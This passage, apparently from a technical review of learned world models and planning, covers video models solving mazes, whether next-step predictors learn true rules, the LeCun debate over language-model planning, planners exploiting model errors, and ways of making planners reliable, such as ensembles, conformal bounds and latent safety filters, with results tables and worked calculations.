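If v is exactly right, this equals (1 − t)x₀ + tε − t(ε − x₀) = x₀. Newman and colleagues converted these estimates of x₀ into images and compared where the movement took place. On 4 × 4 grids, the pattern of movement after 5 of Wan2.2's 40 steps had an average similarity of 0.93 to the final pattern, where 1 means identical. When they added noise to an unfinished video and continued, the route changed by at most 25 per cent on their measure, compared with 68 per cent for videos started from different noise.

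A single video therefore explores few alternative routes after its first steps. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that the unfinished video keeps several possibilities open while the model refines them, which would be a limited form of search. The two findings are compatible if the model does most of its comparing of these possibilities very early.

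Newman and colleagues used the early choice of route to save computation. With 400 network passes, Wan2.2 can finish ten videos, or it can start up to 73, run each for five steps, and finish only the most promising one. A scoring program that knows the positions of the elf, gift and lakes picks which videos to finish. For longer routes, they also used *chaining*, which starts the next video from the last frame of a valid partial solution. The table counts a maze as solved if either of the two best-ranked videos succeeds.

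| Grid | Ten full videos | Early screening | Screening and chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 86.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 6 × 6 | 43.6% | 55.1% | 88.5% |
| 8 × 8 | 22.1% | 33.8% | 46.8% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.9% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

Chaining used up to three times as much computation as the other two methods. It helped most with solutions of 10 to 13 moves, where success was 7 per cent with full videos, 16 per cent with screening and 67 per cent with screening and chaining together. Without chaining, success fell sharply at around 12 moves. The number of lakes made almost no difference, so Newman and colleagues suspect that the video is too short for the elf to finish a long route.

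Some failed videos reached the goal by breaking the rules. In one, the gift jumped to a square beside the elf, and in another, a second elf appeared near the gift. This resembles model exploitation, but there is no separate planner. The same network generates both the elf's actions and the world's response, so nothing forces the response to stay realistic when the route is difficult. A model that takes actions as inputs keeps the actions separate from the response.

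Screening and chaining restore three parts of an ordinary planner: several candidates, a scoring rule and replanning from an intermediate state. Other researchers use a language model for some of this work. In *CollabVR* (2026), a vision-language model proposes one step and checks the resulting clip before proposing the next. Choosing steps one at a time did 13 per cent better, in relative terms, than planning them all in advance with the same compute. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) trains a language model to rewrite the instructions for a video model. Most of the gain on one benchmark came from rewarding correct solutions, which raised the score from 40.3 to 43.4. Adding rewards for preserving the user's intent and matching the image raised it to 44.5.

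### Accurate predictions from the wrong rules

Good predictions don't show that a model has learned the rules behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen.

They then fine-tuned the model on a small number of correct gravitational forces. A model that had learned Newton's laws should have been able to predict the remaining forces from these examples, but this model predicted them poorly. The formula that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravity, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

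This test is one case of what Vafa and colleagues call an *inductive bias probe*. In its simplest form, they assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each true state of a system, fine-tune the model on a few labelled examples and look at its predictions m(x) for new inputs. If φ(x) is the true state behind input x, the two scores are

respecting states = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishing states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)),

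averaged over many sets of labels. The first is high when the model gives the same answer for inputs with the same state, and the second when it gives different answers for different states. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

In the board game Othello, the models tended to group boards by the legal next moves rather than by the positions of the pieces. This is enough to predict a legal next move, but two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later. A planner that looked several moves ahead using such a model could therefore confuse the two boards. Models that did better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on the true state.

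The orbit recordings contained no actions, so the model never had to predict the effect of, for example, firing a rocket. The result also doesn't conflict with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which applies to agents that achieve many goals, not to models that only predict sequences.

### Planning inside a next-step predictor

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, described a simple planning task on which next-step training fails. The model receives a graph with several arms that meet at a central node and must write out the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. Only the first step requires planning, because after that the model can follow the single connection leading outwards.

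During teacher forcing, the model always receives the correct earlier steps, so it can learn to follow connections without learning to choose the right arm. With five arms of four steps each, such a model gets the first step right 20 per cent of the time and the other three every time. Its average accuracy per step is 80 per cent, but it finds the right path only 20 per cent of the time. The transformers that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained failed in this way.

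The task becomes easy if the model writes the path backwards from the goal, because every step then has only one possible continuation. Training the model to predict several steps without seeing the correct earlier ones also helped in some cases. *The Belief State Transformer* (Edward Hu and colleagues, 2024) solved the task by training a model to predict both the next step from the beginning of a sequence and the previous step from its end. The failure therefore comes from one training method rather than from prediction in general.

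A network can also learn to look ahead within a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the chess program Leela Chess Zero's network with search switched off. They replaced the network's internal values for individual squares with values from a slightly different position. In many puzzles, changing the values for a square used by a later move had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. In positions where the network identified a single best line, a simple probe of the internal values predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

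In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz (2025) found signs that Leela's network contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although the results varied greatly between positions. The network had learned from games in which a tree search improved its choices. These experiments therefore show that training can build look-ahead into a network, but they do not show that learning to predict recorded games would be enough.

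### The dispute over language models

Yann LeCun argues that language models cannot properly foresee the consequences of actions and that planning needs a separate world model, a cost function and a search. He says text leaves out much of what people learn about the physical world by seeing and acting. He adds that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each *token* (a word or part of a word), however hard the question is, and doesn't minimize a cost function when it answers.

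LeCun's best-known argument is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of making an answer permanently wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, that probability is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct them. But a software agent can run its code, read the error message and change the code, much as MPC corrects for a slipping wheel. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reported that public models complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a success rate of 50 per cent. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour.

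Tasks of this length involve many decisions that affect later work, so the claim that systems built on language models cannot plan at all is no longer plausible. LeCun's point about physical knowledge is harder to settle with software tasks, because their states and actions are mostly text, which language models handle best.

Visual tasks can still be difficult. In November 2026, *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* tested three reasoning models (versions of Claude, Kimi and Qwen) on 50 interactive mazes each. They solved 6 of the 150 episodes, 4 of them by Claude. None of the solved mazes had a gate and switch or a distracting object, and none needed more than 45 actions. In the median episode, the agent never got closer than 47.5 actions from the goal.

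The success of software agents doesn't show how much of their planning comes from prediction, because at least three other things help them. The first is reinforcement learning. Unlike training to predict the next word in recorded text, it rewards a model for completing tasks, which teaches the model about consequences that matter to a goal.

Language models can also reason in text before acting. A model can write down three possible repairs to a program, work out what each would break, and reject two of them. This amounts to a search, because the model proposes candidates, predicts their results and scores them, all within one network. Although the computation per token is fixed, the model can use more computation on a harder problem by writing a longer answer.

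In software, an agent can also try an action and undo it if it fails, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't undo the damage. An agent that runs a test after every change needs to predict less, because the test shows the result.

To isolate the effect of prediction, researchers would have to compare versions of one model on the same tasks, with and without reinforcement learning, written reasoning and the ability to run code. METR's figures are for systems that have all three.

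## Making a planner reliable enough to trust

A planner that succeeds in most trials can still be too unreliable for a car or for a robot arm that works near people. Reasons include compounding error and model exploitation, in which the planner chooses actions that look good only because of the model's errors.

### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

A planner can exploit its model's errors whenever it picks the best-scoring of many candidate plans. Suppose 300 plans all have a true cost of 100, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The errors average zero, but the planner picks the lowest score, which on average is about 2.9 standard deviations below the true cost. The chosen plan therefore has a predicted cost of about 71 and a true cost of 100. With only 10 plans, the predicted cost would be about 85.

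The mistake does no harm here because all the plans are equally good. If the plans differ, errors can push a worse one to the top. When true costs have a standard deviation of σ_true and errors have one of σ_error, the share of a plan's apparent advantage that is real is on average

σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_error²).

As CEM runs, less of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates tends to carry over to their true costs. Later candidates resemble each other, so their true costs differ less, but the model's errors may not shrink as fast. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* measured this with DINO-WM on the Wall task. The share that carried over was 85 per cent after 10 rounds and 44 per cent after 20. The success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

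The errors on Wall were systematic. In the training data, the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model therefore underestimated how far actions move the agent, so the search chose actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39 to 82 per cent.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early example of exploitation by an agent trained entirely inside a learned model of a Doom game. Monsters shoot fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100. According to the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing in some runs. When the model's predictions were almost deterministic, policies usually got a perfect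 score in the model but did worse than random actions in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random so that the agent couldn't rely on the flaw, but too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that some opportunity for exploitation is almost unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if the model assigns a higher value to one policy than to another that is better in the real environment. For environments with finitely many states and actions, it proves that every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or assigns them all the same value. The proof covers any set of policies that includes all small variations of at least one policy.

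These reversals may be too small to matter, and the paper also bounds their size. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the two cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

The left side is the effective planning horizon. In this bound, the limit on reversals grows with the square of the horizon. With δ = 0.001, the limit is about 0.1 for a horizon of 10 steps and about 10 for a horizon of 100 steps.

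### Penalizing plans the model may be wrong about

A common defence is to train several models and distrust plans on which they disagree. PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues published in 2018, averages each plan's predicted reward over an *ensemble* of networks. MOPO (Tianhe Yu and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy on recordings and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

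where u estimates the model's uncertainty and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a planner that minimizes a cost, the penalty is added instead. Suppose three networks predict costs of 1, 2 and 9 for plan A, and 5 each for plan B. Plan A has the lower average, 4 against 5. If the planner adds the standard deviation, plan A's cost rises to 7.6 and plan B wins.

An ensemble can miss errors because networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this with a simulated car that enters a slippery area, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in world models like Dreamer's. Long rollouts drifted towards familiar regions of latent space, where the networks agreed,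 even as the predictions moved further from reality.

Ensembles can still help. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, a penalty on disagreement among five predictors raised CEM's success on Wall from 39 to 61 per cent. The paper's own remedy, the *round-trip check*, reached 76 per cent without retraining the world model. A small inverse-dynamics network estimates the total action between two successive predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty proportional to the squared difference between that estimate and the total action it planned. If the planned pushes total 10 but the network estimates 4, the squared difference is 36.

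| Model, task and search | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, CEM | 64% | 79% |
| Terver and colleagues' model, Wall, MPPI | 56% | 94% |
| Terver and colleagues' model, Push-T, CEM | 67% | 52% |

These figures are for a single plan without replanning. With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 70 to 81 per cent but made almost no difference on Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds.

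The Push-T result shows why it is worth checking, before adding a penalty, how often a longer search loses a working plan. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and search, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent of them, and the check brought no significant gain.

It is simpler to limit the search to familiar actions, as Hi-LeWM's restricted search does. But clipping each action separately has the same weakness as HWM's clipping of macro-actions. When the planner clipped every action to the range in the training data, success rose to 52 per cent on Wall but fell from 64 to 61 per cent on Cube and from 77 to 70 per cent on TwoRoom.

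### Training on the states a planner reaches

A planner can also take a model into situations that its training data didn't cover. The obvious remedy is to execute the planner's plans, add the actual outcomes to the training data, and train the model on them. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, using gradient descent to plan and a simulator to execute the plans.

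They compared it with *adversarial training*, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, this method finds small changes to the latent state and action that greatly increase the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original next state despite those changes.

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
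|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Agrawal and colleagues found that training on the planner's own results helped only in PointMaze and hardly changed the shape of the cost surface. Adversarial training smoothed the surface and removed many of the local minima where gradient descent gets stuck. Gradient descent could then match or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. More data from the planner is therefore not enough if the search still follows misleading gradients.

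In adversarial training, the target stays the same when the action changes, so large changes may teach the model to ignore real differences between actions. Agrawal and colleagues found that changes that were too large made planning worse. Based on PointMaze, they also described CEM as more robust to model errors than gradient descent. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, CEM with DINO-WM lost none of the problems it had solved in PointMaze but lost 52 per cent of those it had solved on Wall, so its robustness depends on the task.

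A less demanding approach is to collect new data only where the model seems wrong. *MEND* (2026) flags suspicious parts of a predicted scene, then either corrects them during planning or logs them for later training. However, these errors may be hard to detect after a long search. On Cube, 95 per cent of the failed plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real images are, so a prediction can look normal and still be wrong about what the actions will do.

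### Putting a calibrated bound on the error

*Conformal prediction* uses errors from past cases to bound the error in a new one. Suppose a developer measures a model's error in 99 cases that it hasn't trained on and sorts the results. If the new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the old errors is therefore at most 5 per cent. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, although the bound will be wide.

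The bound requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information. A planner can break this condition by choosing which predictions to rely on. In the example with 300 plans, a bound that holds for 95 per cent of plans would almost always fail for the chosen plan, because the search picks the plan whose error makes it look best. The calibration cases should therefore be complete runs of the planner, each with the error of the plan it chose.

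Cao and Bansal use an adaptive version that changes the bound as the robot moves. At each step, the system compares the latent state it predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It then updates the error rate α that it uses to set the next bound:

α ← α + η(0.2 − m),

where m is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With their step size of η = 0.05, a miss lowers α by 0.04 and widens the bound, while a success raises α by 0.01 and allows a narrower one. One miss for every four successes keeps α steady, which gives the target rate of 20 per cent.

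This rule works even if conditions change, but it guarantees only the average over time. After T steps, the proportion of misses is within 17/T of the target, so it can be as high as 37 per cent after 100 steps and 21.7 per cent after 1,000. The misses could also all come at the most dangerous moments. Cao and Bansal also cap the size of the bound, and the guarantee for the capped version again requires exchangeable runs.

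### Filters that block unsafe actions

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could make failure unavoidable. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) defines the unsafe states as all those from which failure is inevitable. For example, a car that is 10 metres from a wall and needs 15 metres to stop is already in an unsafe state, although it hasn't crashed yet.

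Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute these states inside a world model. A classifier l(z) learns from labelled examples to give failed states a negative score. A second network then learns a safety value,

V(z) = min{l(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. V is negative if the system has failed or if every available action leads to failure. When the predicted next state has a value above a chosen threshold, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over and chooses the safest action.

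The filter can work with any planner, policy or human operator. Nakamura and colleagues used it to stop a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag or knocking over objects, failures that are hard to describe as simple collisions. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify what to avoid by providing an image while the system is running.

Because V is learned inside the world model, it can inherit the model's mistakes. Cao and Bansal therefore apply their adaptive bound to the filter. They search for the lowest value among all latent states within the bound, instead of using the value of the predicted next state. When recent predictions have been poor, the bound widens and the backup policy takes over sooner.

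Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each filter ran on replays of 60 successful and 60 failed attempts, for 480 runs in total. When the camera images were delayed, their adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three. It was slower, at about 40 milliseconds per step compared with 17 to 18, and in simulation it left more tasks unfinished when they disturbed the model. It also has to observe an error before it can react, and they say it gives no formal safety guarantee.

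### Hazards that the encoder leaves out

A filter that uses only latent states can't distinguish two situations that have the same latent state. If an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other, the filter must allow it in both or refuse it in both, whatever classifier or threshold it uses.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this with a ball rolling through a maze with a movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the camera images. They compared filters that read three kinds of latent state, and calibrated each filter to accept at most 2 per cent of dangerous actions.

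| Encoder used by the filter | Dangerous actions accepted | Dangerous actions accepted, block only | Scene pairs distinguished | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's encoder | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| World model's encoder, also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

All three filters roughly met the 2 per cent target, but the first missed 15.3 per cent of the dangers caused by the block. An average can hide such a gap. For example, if blocks cause 10 per cent of dangers and the filter misses 15 per cent of those but only 0.5 per cent of the rest, it misses just under 2 per cent overall.

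The separate encoder also made the filter more useful. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. With a filter that used the separate encoder, it still reached 72 per cent, and collisions fell to 7 per cent. The filter that used the world model's encoder reduced collisions to 4 per cent, but mostly by stopping the planner, which then reached only 39 per cent of goals. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model.

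Any guarantee for such a filter rests on assumptions that the calibration data can't fully check.

| The guarantee assumes that | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| The encoder keeps whatever separates safe situations from dangerous ones | The world model's encoder dropped the block in the maze |
| The sensors show the danger in time | A camera may not show ice on a road, and its images may arrive late |
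| New situations resemble the calibration cases | Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, but a planner chooses its actions |
| The calibration data include the relevant failures | The most serious failures may never appear in a fixed dataset, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out |
| The backup action is itself safe | Braking stops the ball safely, but sudden braking on a motorway can cause a collision |

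### What a driving score measures

In driving, a planner's score can depend heavily on how safety is treated. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a latent world model that predicts what a car's front camera will see after a given movement. The planner compares 256 possible four-second paths and chooses the one whose predicted latent state is closest to that of a goal image. It takes 0.8 seconds per scene, compared with 92 seconds for DINO-WM.

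They tested it on 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, a collection of recorded drives, using a measure called the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score. For each scene, the score is

C × A × D × T × (5P + 5M + 2L + 2H + 2E)/16.

The first four terms, the *safety multipliers*, cover at-fault collisions (C), staying on the drivable area (A), driving in the right direction (D) and obeying traffic lights (T). The terms in brackets measure progress (P), the time margin before a possible collision (M), lane keeping (L) and two aspects of comfort (H and E). The score leaves out E when there is no neighbouring scene to compare with.

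A path that makes good progress and stays comfortable might get 0.9 for the part in brackets. If it leaves the road, A is zero, which makes the whole score zero. If 20 of 100 such paths leave the road, the average falls from 90 to 72 on a 100-point scale.

AD-E2E-JEPA scored 84.1 without the safety multipliers and 67.3 with them. Its biggest problem was leaving the drivable area. It scored 82.0 out of 100 for staying inside, compared with 95.2 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 99.6 for obeying traffic lights. LeWorldModel scored 66.7 without the multipliers and 39.8 with them.

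The gap is not surprising, because the planner's cost function has no safety term. It measures only the distance to the goal image, so a path across a pavement gets no extra penalty if it ends in the right place. Comparing all 8,192 paths in the planner's library raised the full score to 72.9, but took 18.2 seconds to plan four seconds of driving. More candidates helped here, perhaps because the planner chose from a fixed library of realistic paths without refining them against the model.

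The goal image also gives the planner information that a real car wouldn't have. The recorded car's camera took it four seconds later, so it shows where the human driver went. A policy that Zhu and colleagues trained to imitate drivers, using part of the same model, scored 85.4 with the safety multipliers and without seeing the goal image. The planning test is therefore useful for comparing world models, but it doesn't show that the planner is ready to drive.

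### How many trials reliability takes

As with a chain of subgoals, the success rates of a task's stages multiply. Ten independent stages that each succeed 95 per cent of the time give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent for the whole task. To reach 99 per cent overall, each stage has to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time. Retrying can help a great deal, though not after a crash. If the system can detect every failure, undo it and try once more with the same chance of success, each stage's success rate rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the whole task's rises from about 60 to about 97.5 per cent.

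The same calculation applies to safety filters. If a filter misses 2 per cent of dangerous actions and each miss is independent, it has about a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one of 50 such actions.

Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. HWM succeeded in 35 of its 50 trials with the cup. If those trials were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would be roughly 55 to 82 per cent. But they were closer to ten independent tests, so it may be fairer to treat the result as seven successes in ten, which widens the interval to between 35 and 93 per cent.

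Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. A developer therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 470 in total. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

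At two minutes per trial, 300 trials take ten hours, which is practical for a robot arm, while 3,000 take 100 hours. The trials also have to cover the situations the robot will meet in use, in realistic proportions. Retraining the model, moving the camera or lengthening the search can change how often the system fails, so earlier trials may not be valid evidence for the new version.
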